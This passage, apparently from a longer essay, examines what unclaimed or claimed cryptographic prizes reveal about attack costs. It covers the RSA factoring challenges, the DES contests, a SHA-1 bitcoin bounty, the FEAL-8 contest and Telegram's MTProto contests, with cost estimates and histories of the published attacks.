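| Number | Core-years | At $25 each | At $250 each | Prize once offered |
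|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 2,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| RSA-250 | 2,700 | $67,500 | $675,000 | None in the 2001 list |
| RSA-1024 (estimate) | 2,000,000 | $50 million | $500 million | $100,000 |

Cook's guess dates from December 2019, so it suits RSA-250. It is probably too low for RSA-768, because computing power was more expensive ten years earlier. The prize would at best have covered the rent on the machines, leaving nothing for the people who wrote the software and ran it for months.

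The gap is much wider for RSA-1024. Kleinjung and his colleagues estimated that it is about 1,000 times harder to factor than RSA-768, which gives the two million core-years in the table. At the lowest price, that much computing would cost 500 times the prize.

In 2005, the unclaimed $100,000 prize for factoring RSA-1024 gave no reason to favour a cost estimate of $1 million over one of $1 billion. At either cost, no one who had to pay for the machines would have done it for the prize. Slashdot's *Win $200,000 In RSA's Factoring Challenge*, which publicised the new prizes in 2001, had already remarked that winning any of them would probably take more computing power than the money could buy.

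The unclaimed prize is only weak evidence against a secret shortcut that would make RSA-1024 cost less than $100,000 to factor. Anyone who found one could expect fame for publishing it even without a prize, and intelligence agencies would have had reason to pay far more than the prize for exclusive use of it. The prize would have made a difference only to an unusual person who cared too little about fame to publish without it and too little about money to sell the shortcut.

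Rental prices also overstate the cost for someone who already has the machines. The volunteers of 1994 used idle workstations, and the RSA-250 team used research clusters at universities and national centres. As Schneier said of the RSA contests, the problem already interested the people who worked on it, and these groups went on factoring after the prizes ended. If RSA-1024 remains unfactored, that is evidence about what such groups can do with the machines they can borrow, whether or not there was ever a prize.

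### What the factored numbers are worth

A better estimate of the cost comes from factoring smaller numbers and extrapolating. Cryptographers can do this because the running time of the best factoring methods grows in a fairly regular way. For the number field sieve, the fastest known method for large numbers on ordinary computers, the work needed to factor n is roughly

L(n) = exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

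where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The formula omits a correction term that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it is better for comparing two numbers than for pricing one. If factoring n₁ took a time t, factoring n₂ should take about t × L(n₂)/L(n₁).

For a 768-bit number, ln n is about 532, ln ln n is about 6.28, and the exponent is 53.0. For a 1,024-bit number, ln n is about 710, ln ln n is about 6.56, and the exponent is 60.1. The larger number is therefore e^7.1, or about 1,200, times as hard to factor, close to the factor of 1,000 that Kleinjung and his colleagues gave. For 2,048 bits the exponent is 81.0, which makes factoring more than a trillion times as hard as for RSA-768. The missing correction could matter a great deal over such a large difference in size, but hardly enough to bring the cost down to the $200,000 prize.

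Atkins and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on the quadratic sieve, which has a similar formula. Scaling up from a 116-digit number, researchers had predicted that a 120-digit one would take 950 mips-years (a mips-year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions a second). It took 825. Scaling up from 120 digits gave a prediction of 4,200 for RSA-129, which actually took 4,000 to 6,000. The solvers also ran experiments beforehand, which indicated that sieving would take less than 6,000 mips-years. They therefore knew roughly how much computing the job would take before they started, which nobody can learn from an unclaimed prize.

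One weakness of the method is that the computing time needed to factor a number of a given size keeps falling. By the formula, an 829-bit number should take about six times as much work as a 768-bit number, or about 12,000 core-years, but RSA-250, which has 829 bits, took 2,700. Faster cores and better software had cut the computing time by a factor of more than four in ten years. Nadia Heninger, a computer scientist on the RSA-250 team, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that researchers need to set such records regularly to keep recommended key sizes up to date. Others similarly forecast that the cost of finding collisions in the hash function SHA-1 would fall.

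The formula's other weakness is that it applies only to a known method. Atkins and colleagues estimated that a 512-bit key would take their quadratic sieve at least 500,000 mips-years, but warned that the newer number field sieve might do better and declined to make a firm prediction. They did conclude that anybody with a few million dollars and a few months could break such a key. Five years later, a group led by Herman te Riele factored RSA-155, a 512-bit number.

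An extrapolated cost is therefore an upper limit on the cost of breaking a system, because someone may have a better method than the published one. A lower limit requires some reason to think that nobody has one. For factoring, the main reason is the decades of peer analysis that Schneier credited for the trust in RSA, and the prizes added very little to that analysis.

### The DES challenges

RSA Security also ran contests to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a widely used American cipher with a 56-bit key. Anyone could calculate in advance how much computation this would take. One way to break DES is to try all 2^56 keys, about 72 quadrillion. A machine that tests 100 billion keys a second needs 720,000 seconds, or a little over eight days, to try them all, and on average it finds the right key in half that time. This estimate doesn't depend on new mathematics or require anyone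 to solve smaller instances first.

The company wanted people to win because it hoped to show that the key was too short. Volunteers took 96 days to find the first key in 1997, and another volunteer project took 39 days in early 1998. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took 56 hours with a machine it had built for $250,000. The $10,000 prize covered 4% of that. The foundation and the second volunteer project worked together on the last contest in 1999 and finished in less than a day.

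DES would have been just as weak if nobody had claimed those prizes. Calculations had already shown that a government or a large company could afford to break it, and the foundation built the machine to demonstrate this publicly. The claimed prizes persuaded people who would not have trusted the calculations.

### The record in 2026

RSA-250 held the record for more than six years. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. He used the number field sieve with existing open-source software, which AI coding agents helped him adapt to run on graphics processors (GPUs). According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at about $414,000, or $84 per GPU-day. He estimated that he had cut the practical cost of sieving about tenfold from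 the previous public state of the art. Lu said the job used spare capacity at "no marginal cost", according to a Hacker News discussion in which one participant objected that a busy processor uses more electricity than an idle one.

Later that month Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of RSA-896. Anthropic's model Claude had helped him move the same software to GPUs. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* (2026) reports that he used up to 2,048 GPUs for ten days, or about 30 GPU-years. At Lu's price of $84 per GPU-day, that would cost about $920,000, twelve times the $75,000 that RSA once offered for this number. This is a rough figure, since Lu and Weis may have used different GPUs. Weis stressed that he had not significantly sped up the algorithm itself and that RSA-2048 was as safe as before.

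By the formula, RSA-1024 should take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. That would be 900 GPU-years, which would cost $28 million at Lu's price and take Weis's 2,048 GPUs a little over five months. These estimates ignore the extra memory needed for the matrix step. They are consistent with Weis's warning that owners of large data centres are becoming able to attack old 1,024-bit keys. The $28 million is 280 times the old prize, but far less than the 2009 figures implied for all but the cheapest core-years.

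The challenge could be won only by factoring, and the record also concerns only factoring. In autumn 2026 Heninger and other researchers described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The attacker needs temporary access to a service that applies the private key to any number it receives, without the padding that most systems add. After a great many queries, the attacker can forge signatures offline. For a 1,024-bit key, the computation took the equivalent of about 1,380 core-years, roughly half the work that went into RSA-250. Factoring the 1,024-bit key would take an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years.

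The attack is limited. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* notes that unpadded RSA is rare in ordinary website certificates, that an attacker might need billions of queries, and that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. But if a system does answer unpadded RSA queries, breaking it takes far less computing power than factoring its key. Unclaimed factoring prizes could not have revealed this, because a forged signature would not have won one.

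### Rumours and quantum computers

In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard it many times about OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't know how much credence to give it. He later struck the comment out. Elon Musk said he had heard the same from several people. Neither company has published such a method. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) explains that the paper Anthropic released on 30 November concerned other cryptosystems. Google Research did publish factoring results on 25 November, but *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) describes them as improvements to slower methods that don't break RSA.

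A company that could factor RSA-2048 could prove it in a minute by publishing the factors. None has done so, which is weak evidence against the rumour that one can, because a company might well keep the method quiet while banks and governments changed their systems. The prize for RSA-2048, which RSA Laboratories withdrew in 2007, would not have altered that decision.

The other threat has been public since 1994, when Peter Shor devised an algorithm that would factor large numbers quickly on a big enough quantum computer. Such a machine uses qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, which are so prone to error that most of them are needed to correct the others. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut* (2026) reports that estimates for breaking RSA-2048 fell from about 20 million physical qubits in 2019 to under a million in a 2025 paper by Craig Gidney of Google. In March 2026,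 *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gave an estimate of about 67,000 to 102,000 for a machine built from atoms, which would run faster with more qubits. The 10,000 in the title refers to Shor's algorithm in general, and RSA-2048 needs more. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) put the requirement at 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days.

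These figures rest on different assumptions about hardware that nobody has built, and their fall partly reflects bolder assumptions. For this reason, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares only estimates with similar assumptions. It also notes that a smaller machine with more demanding specifications may be harder to build than a larger one. The October estimate comes from a team led by the French firm Alice & Bob, which makes cat qubits, a type designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. It assumes that a qubit goes 100 years on average without an error of the suppressed kind. The firm has achieved 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If the interval were about an hour, the requirement would double to about 45,000 qubits.

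RSA offered its prizes from 1991 to 2007, when no quantum computer was close to factoring the numbers on the list. The entrants worked only on methods for ordinary computers, so their failures give no information about how long a quantum computer would take to factor RSA-2048.

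## SHA-1 collisions and a bounty in bitcoin

In September 2013 the bitcoin developer Peter Todd offered a small bitcoin bounty for a collision in SHA-1, then one of the most widely used hash functions. Like the larger RSA prizes, the bounty was worth far less than it would cost to win, and nobody claimed it until February 2017. By then it was worth about $2,900, while renting the computing power used to find the collision would have cost more than $100,000.

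### Two kinds of collision

SHA-1, which the American standards agency NIST published in 1995, reduces any file to a 160-bit hash. Software compares hashes to check whether a file has changed. Digital signatures also depend on them, because signing software signs the hash and not the whole document. If two contracts have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid on the other.

Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than hashes, so a hash function's security depends on how hard they are to find. Anyone can search by brute force, hashing files until two match. In a group of 23 people there is an even chance that two share a birthday, but it takes 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours. Similarly, a brute-force search for any matching pair of n-bit hashes takes about 1.25 × 2^(n/2) attempts on average, or about 1.5 × 10^24 for SHA-1, while matching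 one particular hash, called a preimage attack, takes about 2^n attempts.

In an ordinary collision, both files open with the same data and then differ in a short, random-looking stretch that the attack generates. The attacker has little control over that stretch, so these collisions are hard to exploit. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts from two different openings and computes data to add to each until the hashes agree. Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* explains that the openings can carry meaningful content, such as the victim's name in one certificate and the attacker's in the other. In 2008 researchers used a chosen-prefix collision in an older hash function, MD5, to forge the credentials of an authority that vouches for secure websites.

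### Twelve years between the attack and the collision

In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published an attack that would find a SHA-1 collision in about 2^69 hash computations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than brute force.

SHA-1 works through a file in blocks of 64 bytes. It keeps a running value of 160 bits, mixes each block into it over 80 steps, and outputs the final value. The attack needs two files that differ in two consecutive blocks. The differences in the first block leave a small difference between the two running values, and the differences in the second block cancel it. The running values are then identical, so the attacker can add the same ending to both files and they will still collide. The attacker can control the first 16 steps of each block directly and influence about eight more. In the remaining steps the planned differences occur only by chance, so most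 of the computation goes into trying enormous numbers of blocks.

An attack of 2^69 took more computation than anyone could run, so researchers worked on versions of SHA-1 with fewer steps. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) lists the results: 2^35 computations for 64 steps, 2^44 for 70, 2^50.7 for 73 and 2^57.7 for 75. Extrapolating from these results is like factoring smaller numbers to predict the work needed for larger ones, but much less accurate. If the last five steps had multiplied the work by as much as the five from 70 to 75 did, the full 80 steps would have taken about 2^71. The first collision took only 2^63.1 because the methods had improved.

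In 2009 Cameron McDonald, Philip Hawkes and Josef Pieprzyk announced an attack on SHA-1 that they estimated would need 2^52 computations, but withdrew their paper when they found that the estimate was wrong. In 2013 Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, published an attack that needed about 2^61 computations, and the team that found the first collision built on it.

Money was one reason nobody ran these attacks sooner. Under assumptions Jesse Walker of Intel used in 2012, 2^69 computations would have cost about $1.4 billion, and even 2^60 would have cost millions. Thomas Peyrin described the same obstacle for chosen-prefix collisions in *SHA-1 collision attacks are now actually practical and a looming danger* (2019). His group first estimated the cost at $1 million, which he called "an amount of money we simply don't have".

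The published estimates also left out some of the work's difficulty. An attacker can design the second pair of blocks only after finding the first, and designing it was much harder than Stevens and his co-authors had expected from the literature. At one point the system of equations for the opening steps had no solution, which threatened the whole project until they found a way round it. *We Have Broken SHA-1 in Practice*, the team's own account, dates the collaboration between Stevens and Google to two years before the announcement.

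There was also little to gain from a collision. Cryptographers already considered SHA-1 broken, and NIST had deprecated it in 2011. A criminal who spent millions on an ordinary collision would have struggled to use it.

According to Stevens and colleagues, many companies were reluctant to replace SHA-1 largely because a real collision had seemed impractical for eleven years. They treated the lack of a collision much as a company treats an unclaimed prize, as a sign of security. The delay did show that the attack was expensive, but its cost was falling the whole time.

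### Forecasts and costs

*When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* (Schneier, 2012) republished a forecast that Walker had made on a mailing list. Walker assumed that the attack took 2^60 hash computations, each requiring about 2^14 cycles on a processor core, for a total of 2^74 cycles. A 32-core server runs about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack needed 2^13, or 8,192, server-years. At Amazon's rate of about $350 per server-year, he estimated the cost at $2.77 million, using rounded arithmetic. He then assumed that rental prices would stay fixed while servers doubled in power every 18 months.

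In 2015 Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Peyrin found a collision in SHA-1's compression function, the part that mixes one block into the running value. This was not yet a SHA-1 collision, because they chose the starting value, which SHA-1 fixes. The search took ten days on 64 GPUs. From this they projected that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 on rented GPUs. The Register, in *Crypto cadre cloud-cracks SHA-1 with just $75k of compute cost*, reported the lower figure as money they had already spent.

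The table sets Walker's forecast beside what came later. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 are interpolated from his doubling rule.

| Year | Walker's forecast for a collision | Later estimates and results |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000, projected |
| 2017 | $275,000 | First collision; about $110,000 to rent the machines |
| 2018 | $173,000 | |
| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 for a collision; $45,000 for a chosen-prefix collision |
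| 2021 | $43,000 | |

The 2017 collision took about 6,500 CPU-years and 100 GPU-years. Stevens, Karpman and colleagues say on their website that 110 GPUs could do the work in a year, while brute force would need 12 million. The $110,000 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It’s Finally Time to Ditch It*, which describes it as the price of rented cloud computing, but the team used Google's infrastructure. The figure probably leaves out the CPU-years, so the 2015 projection may have been a little low.

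Leurent and Peyrin's cost estimates for 2020 are based on renting a gaming GPU for $35 a month. At that price, an ordinary SHA-1 collision, which takes 27 GPU-years, costs about $11,000, and a chosen-prefix collision, which takes 107, costs about $45,000. They computed the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 with 900 GPUs over two months, or 150 GPU-years. They paid $75,000, about $42 a month per GPU, because rents had been higher and they lost some time preparing the attack. They used the collision to make two encryption keys, one in a victim's name and one in the attacker's, such that a third party's signature on the attacker's key was also valid on the key in the victim's name.

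Walker had warned that his figures were probably too high because they left out GPUs, custom hardware and any improvement in the attack. He was right about GPUs, which did most of the computation in 2017 and all of it in 2020. Leurent and Peyrin also improved the attack, cutting the work for an ordinary collision on the same GPU from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2, a factor of about 11.

Two readers of Schneier's blog found other problems on the day of the post. Ilya Albrekht pointed out that a current Intel processor needed 4.6 cycles per byte, or about 300 per block, while Walker had assumed more than 16,000. Kevin Bowling objected that the server Amazon rented for $350 a year was about ten times weaker than the one in the calculation. Together, the two corrections would cut the forecast for 2012 by a factor of five to six, to about $500,000. Walker replied that his model could be wrong in many ways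 and invited people to fix it. Stevens, whose attack Walker had priced, said the same month that the costs "might even be significantly lower", according to CWI's *Security guru Schneier* (2012).

Walker's forecast underestimated the work a collision would take. It used a theoretical figure of 2^60 computations, but the 2017 team did the equivalent of 2^63.1, over eight times as many. The team attributed the excess to the inefficiency of GPUs, the trouble of running a job across several data centres, and the difficulty of the second pair of blocks. The forecast was still too high overall because it overestimated the price of each computation by a larger factor.

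The estimates were rough, but they had practical effects that the lack of a collision did not. Soon after the 2015 projection, the CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for website certificates, dropped a proposal to keep allowing new SHA-1 certificates.

### Todd's bounty

People usually lock bitcoins with a key, but they can also use a script, a short program that releases the coins to anyone who supplies inputs that satisfy it. Todd (2013), in *REWARD offered for hash collisions for SHA1, SHA256, RIPEMD160 and others*, announced several bounties locked this way. The SHA-1 script takes two messages and checks that they differ and that their SHA-1 hashes are equal. To show that the idea worked, he included a bounty for a "collision" in the absolute value function, along with the transaction that had collected it using 1 and −1.

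The script removes the risk that the sponsor will judge a claim unfairly or refuse to pay, which discourages entrants in other contests. But a claim has no signature tying it to the claimant, so any miner (an operator of the computers that add transactions to bitcoin's public ledger) could copy the two messages and collect the money instead. Todd advised claimants to mine the block containing their claim themselves. He warned that if the bounty were large enough, other miners might find it profitable to rewrite the ledger to take it.

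Bitcoin's scripting language also limited each message to 520 bytes. The 2017 collision fits because it takes only 320 bytes, 192 for the shared opening and 128 for the two differing blocks. The 2020 chosen-prefix collision is more dangerous than the 2017 one, which is hard to exploit, but it would not have met Todd's win condition because the nine full blocks it needed after the openings take 576 bytes on their own.

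Anyone could add money to the bounty, which held 2.474 bitcoins by December 2014, but its dollar value changed with the price of bitcoin. When Todd announced the bounties, bitcoin traded at roughly $130, so even 2.5 bitcoins would have been worth about $325, while the attack cost he cited from Schneier's blog was $2.77 million. In December 2014, at roughly $350 a coin, the bounty was worth about $870. A message on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist (2017) implies a price of about $1,150 in late February 2017, which makes the bounty worth about $2,900.

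In 2014 someone on a cryptography mailing list asked whether Sony was using SHA-1 collisions to sabotage file-sharing. Todd (2014), in *Sony finding SHA1 collisions?*, answered by pointing to the unclaimed reward. The reward was weak evidence that Sony had no collisions, because it was only about 1% of the lowest cost anyone projected in 2015, and a company that had paid for a collision to sabotage its opponents would probably not have published it for $870.

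An unclaimed bounty of that size can't show whether a hash function is strong or fairly weak. If the withdrawn 2009 estimate of 2^52 had been correct, a collision would have cost about $11,000 in 2012 on Walker's assumptions. That is less than a two-hundredth of his forecast, but an attacker who wanted only the bounty would still have lost money. At most, the unclaimed bounty showed that nobody already had a collision and was willing to publish it for a few hundred dollars. Governments, at least, were not willing to publish one. In 2012 researchers discovered the espionage program Flame, which some have linked to nation states. Its makers had forged a Microsoft signature with a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 that was secret at the time.

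The bounty might have become informative later. It would have covered the cost of Leurent and Peyrin's $11,000 collision once a bitcoin was worth about $4,450, and bitcoin traded above $7,000 in January 2020. If nobody had published a collision by then, and the bounty had gone unclaimed for another year or two, that would have been some evidence that the attack was harder than Leurent and Peyrin believed.

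### Who collected it

Stevens and his co-authors announced their collision on 23 February 2017. The same day, a Reddit user noticed that somebody had taken the bounty, according to CoinDesk's *Who Broke the SHA1 Algorithm And What Does It Mean for Bitcoin* (2017), which called the recipient a mystery. Todd thought a third party had used the published result, because the claim came slightly after the announcement and he expected the researchers to claim the money just before it. His inference is reasonable, though the timing doesn't prove it.

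Collecting the bounty took almost no work once the colliding files were public, because the first 320 bytes of each file together made a valid entry. bitcoinjs-guide's *Computational Puzzle* shows programmers how to rebuild the transaction as an exercise.

By Schechter's reasoning, a collected reward is an upper limit on the cost of breaking a system. For SHA-1, that limit would be $2,900, but the attack cost at least 38 times as much. The reasoning fails here because Google and CWI, not the claimant, paid for the attack. They did so to show that SHA-1 was unsafe, and would have done so even if Todd had never offered a bounty.

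In another sense, the limit became correct on the day of the announcement, because anyone could then make new pairs of colliding files for almost nothing by adding the same ending to the published blocks. Each new file had to keep the first 320 bytes of a different original, and a collision with any other opening would still have cost as much as before. A claimed prize can therefore be a fair guide to the cost of reusing a break but a very misleading guide to the cost of finding it. An organiser needs to know how the winner got the answer before using the prize to estimate the cost of breaking the system.

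### A prize that could lose its value

Todd offered separate bounties for collisions in SHA-256, RIPEMD-160 and two combinations of them. Bitcoin relies on these functions, so he warned that collecting a bounty might reduce its value. In 2017 he told CoinDesk that anyone who claimed the SHA-256 bounty had "better go spend your bitcoins pretty quick".

The main threat to the value of the SHA-256 bounty is how other bitcoin holders would react to a claim. In the 2014 discussion, Todd explained that stealing bitcoins generally takes a preimage attack, and that a collision is enough only in certain escrow arrangements where the thief controls the script. But holders might sell before they found out which kind of attack it was. A claimant can't sell the coins until the claim is on the public ledger, where everybody can see that SHA-256 has failed. If the price fell by 90% in the meantime, she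 would get a tenth of the advertised prize. She would do better to bet against bitcoin before claiming, or to publish the collision for the fame and ignore the bounty. Any firm that paid for breaks of its own product in its own shares would have the same problem.

The SHA-256 bounty opened with 0.1 bitcoin, worth about $13. The data file in *boha*, a software package on docs.rs that tracks such puzzles, still listed it as unsolved in May 2026, with a prize of about 0.277 bitcoin. The undated bitcoinjs guide describes all four hash bounties other than the one for SHA-1 as unclaimed.

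RIPEMD-160 also produces 160-bit hashes, so brute force should take about as many computations as for SHA-1, or roughly 12 million GPU-years by the 2017 team's figure. An attack 1,000 times faster would still need 12,000 GPU-years, or about $5 million at Leurent and Peyrin's rental price. Cryptographers would call this a serious break, but the RIPEMD-160 bounty would very probably remain unclaimed.

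## Contests that weak systems survived

A weak system can survive a contest with a serious prize and capable entrants, either because the rules exclude the attacks that would work or because nobody has found one yet. Nobody won the contest for the cipher FEAL, because the rules gave entrants too little data for the attacks that broke it. The messaging app Telegram ran two contests without a winner, under rules that left out the worst flaw in its early encryption. The contest for SIKE, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, allowed any method of attack. For a year nobody had one fast enough to solve the larger challenge, until two mathematicians found a method that solved it in minutes.

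### FEAL and its 1,024 blocks

NTT, the Japanese telephone company, published FEAL in 1987 as a cipher that would run fast in software. It encrypts eight bytes at a time under a 64-bit key, scrambling each block in several rounds. By 1988 a cryptanalyst had broken the first version, which had four rounds, and NTT had released FEAL-8, which has eight.

Cryptanalysts sort attacks by what the attacker has to work with. In a ciphertext-only attack, she sees only the encrypted output. In a known-plaintext attack, she also has some of the matching original text, and in a chosen-plaintext attack, she can get texts she chooses encrypted. A contest that supplies only ciphertext therefore excludes every attack that compares a cipher's inputs with its outputs, so entrants may be unable to try an attack they know would break the cipher.

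In *The FEAL-8 Cryptosystem and a Call for Attack*, Miyaguchi (1990) offered one million yen, roughly $7,000 at the time, to the first person who could find the key. Entrants received 8,192 bytes of text with the matching ciphertext, and had from August 1989 to August 1991. They paid their own costs and didn't have to explain their method. These rules were more generous than those Schneier described, in which the designers handed out an encrypted file and asked for the original text.

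Miyaguchi, one of FEAL's two designers, issued the call in reply to an attack on FEAL-8 that Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, had demonstrated in March 1989. Journals reported that the attack needed only ciphertext, but Miyaguchi believed that it needed chosen plaintexts. He argued that it would threaten FEAL-8 in practice only if the attacker could feed special texts into the system, the system encrypted each block separately, and the key never changed. Users could easily avoid any one of these conditions.

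In the first stage of the contest, NTT used a fixed key and encrypted each block separately, but it chose the texts itself, which ruled out Shamir's attack. To reach the final stage, entrants had to find a key from known text. They could then choose their own texts, but only 8,192 bytes for each key, and they had to submit them all in advance. NTT would combine each block with the previous block's ciphertext before encrypting it, so entrants couldn't control what went into the cipher. Miyaguchi wrote that "no successful attack is anticipated" and that NTT would go on using FEAL-8.

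Cryptographers kept breaking FEAL-8 anyway. Mitsuru Matsui's *Celebrating the 25th year of FEAL* (2012) lists the published attacks on it and what each one needed. The contest's 8,192 bytes come to 1,024 blocks.

| Attack on FEAL-8 | Year | Blocks needed | Multiple of the contest's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardy-Corfdir and Gilbert | 1990 | 10,000 chosen | 10 |
| Biham and Shamir | 1991 | 2,000 chosen | 2 |
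| Matsui and Yamagishi | 1992 | 2^15 to 2^28 known | 32 or more |
| Biham | 1994 | 2^24 known | 16,384 |

These attacks need so much data because most of them exploit slight statistical regularities. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts pairs of texts that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences that appear in the output more often than chance would produce. In linear cryptanalysis, the attacker looks for simple equations between the bits of the plaintext, the ciphertext and the key that hold slightly more or less than half the time. A flawed cipher can look sound over the first thousand blocks, just as a coin that lands heads 51% of the time looks fair over the first hundred tosses.

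A real eavesdropper would often have more than 1,024 blocks. The smallest amount of known plaintext in the table, 2^15 blocks, is 256 kilobytes. A link running at the 1,000 kilobits a second that Miyaguchi quoted for four-round FEAL would carry that much in about two seconds, though the eavesdropper would still have to know what the text said. The attack may not be quick with so little data. Matsui and Yamagishi claimed only that it was faster than trying every key, and a 64-bit key takes 256 times as many trials as a DES key.

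Some of the world's best cryptanalysts were working on FEAL-8, and at least one team published a break while the contest was open, but that break couldn't have won the million yen. Lack of awareness or incentive therefore explains little about why the prize went unclaimed.

Matsui thought cryptanalysts had since gone too far the other way, often assuming an absurdly powerful attacker. In 2012 he offered $1,500 for a known-plaintext attack on FEAL-8X, a version with a 128-bit key. He published up to 2^20 pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, and the prize would go to whoever found the key with the fewest. *The FEAL Cipher Prize Problem* (Matsui, 2013) reports that one group solved it with 2^20 pairs on 24 July 2013 and another with 2^15 three days later. In August the first group, Eli Biham and Yaniv Carmeli, solved it with 2^14.

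Even that winning entry used 16 times as much data as NTT had supplied, so the 1989 contest might still have no winner if the key had been too long to find by brute force. Matsui's rules made the contest a measure of how much data an attack needed. From a result such as "2^14 pairs are enough", users can work out how often to change their keys, which they could not learn from a prize that nobody had won.

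### Telegram's first contest

The messaging app Telegram uses its own encryption protocol, MTProto. In December 2013, Telegram offered $200,000 from its backer Pavel Durov to the first person to break the protocol, as The Next Web's *Secure messaging app Telegram offers $200,000* (2013) reported. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, the prize would pay for 1,600 hours of work. The contest ran for two and a half months.

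To win Telegram's contest, entrants had to work out a secret email address and write to it. The address appeared in a message that a user named Paul sent every day to a user named Nick. In its *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ*, Telegram promised entrants a description of the protocol, the app's source code and a running log of Paul's encrypted traffic. They could also send altered packets to the server. If nobody won, the company would have "indirect evidence that decrypting our traffic is no easy task". The contest could support little more than that modest claim.

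Moxie Marlinspike, who developed the encrypted messenger that became Signal, responded by publishing a deliberately bad protocol and challenging Telegram's developers to break it under the same conditions. The protocol did not check who was at the other end of a conversation. It used RSA with no padding and too short a key, an obsolete hash function, and a random number generator that many cryptographers suspected of containing a back door. He argued that even a protocol this weak would survive a contest like Telegram's.

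He may have made his example slightly too weak. It appears to reuse the same key for every 16-byte block of a message, so an eavesdropper who guesses a few characters of one block learns the key at those positions and can read the same positions in all the others. That might have been enough to win. The missing identity check supports his argument better, because to exploit it an attacker has to get between two users and impersonate each to the other, which Telegram's entrants could not do.

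Within days, Telegram's real protocol turned out to have a flaw of that sort. Two phones starting a "secret chat" agree on a key by exchanging numbers through Telegram's server. A dishonest server could carry out a separate exchange with each phone, then decrypt every message and re-encrypt it before passing it on. To guard against this, the app turns each phone's key into a picture, and the users can compare the two. If the server has made two different keys, the pictures don't match.

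But in the early protocol, each phone combined the agreed secret with a nonce, a number the server sent. It combined them with XOR, which writes 0 where two strings of bits agree and 1 where they differ. Suppose a dishonest server has agreed on the secret 1100 with Alice and 1010 with Bob. If it sends Alice the nonce 0101 and Bob the nonce 0011, both get the key 1001. Their pictures then match even though the server knows the key.

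By 21 December 2013, x7mz, a user of the Russian site Habrahabr, had found a flaw that meant Telegram's users had to trust its server. Telegram's *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013) announced a reward of $100,000 for him, but noted that his discovery "would not help him decipher the traffic and win the contest". The contest assumed that the server could be trusted. Telegram decided on the sum only after it had the report, so the reward doesn't measure how hard the flaw was to find.

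The company said the nonce was there to help phones with poor random number generators. Filippo Valsorda rejected this explanation in *The Most Backdoor-Looking Bug I’ve Ever Seen*. The server chooses the nonce, so the nonce can't protect users from the server, which secret chats are meant to keep out. Anyone else who can intercept messages between a phone and the server can also see the nonce, so it doesn't stop them either. Valsorda stopped short of calling the nonce a deliberate back door.

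### Wider rules and the flaws they still left out

Telegram (2014) opened a second contest that November, with a $300,000 prize and much wider rules. Entrants now played the part of an attacker who controlled the company's servers. By sending commands to a bot, they could start as many secret chats between Paul and Nick as they liked. They could read, alter, replay or withhold anything that passed between the two, and have their own texts encrypted. At least one of the first ten messages in each chat would contain the secret address.

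These rules would have covered the nonce flaw, which Telegram had already removed, but they still left out a good deal. Paul and Nick always carried out every security check and compared their pictures, which many real users never do. Telegram also left out the layer of encryption between the app and the server. That was reasonable, because someone who controls the server can get past it, but ordinary Telegram chats have only that layer. Valsorda pointed out that secret chats are off by default and don't work for groups, so the contest tested a mode that most messages never use.

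A separate $100,000 was available to anyone who could get the bot to accept a forged ciphertext that decrypted to a text the bot had never encrypted in that chat. In spring 2015, a few weeks after the contest closed, Jakob Jakobsen and Claudio Orlandi of Aarhus University examined the code and found that an attacker could turn any valid ciphertext into a different one that decrypted to the same message. Cryptographers count this as a failure because a sound scheme should reject anything the sender didn't produce. It would not have earned the bonus, however, because the bot had already encrypted that message. The two researchers stressed that they saw no way to use the flaw to read messages.

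Telegram had moved to a second version of its protocol by the time Martin Albrecht and his colleagues analysed it in *Four Attacks and a Proof for Telegram* (2023). They studied the layer between app and server, which the 2014 contest had skipped. They proved that a slightly modified form of that layer is secure, under assumptions nobody had studied before, and found four attacks on the protocol as Telegram ran it. One let somebody on the network reorder a user's messages. The Daily Swig's *Vulnerabilities highlight risks of 'knit-your-own' crypto* described two others, both impractical. One would need millions of messages and careful timing to recover some text, and the other, which targeted key setup, would need billions.

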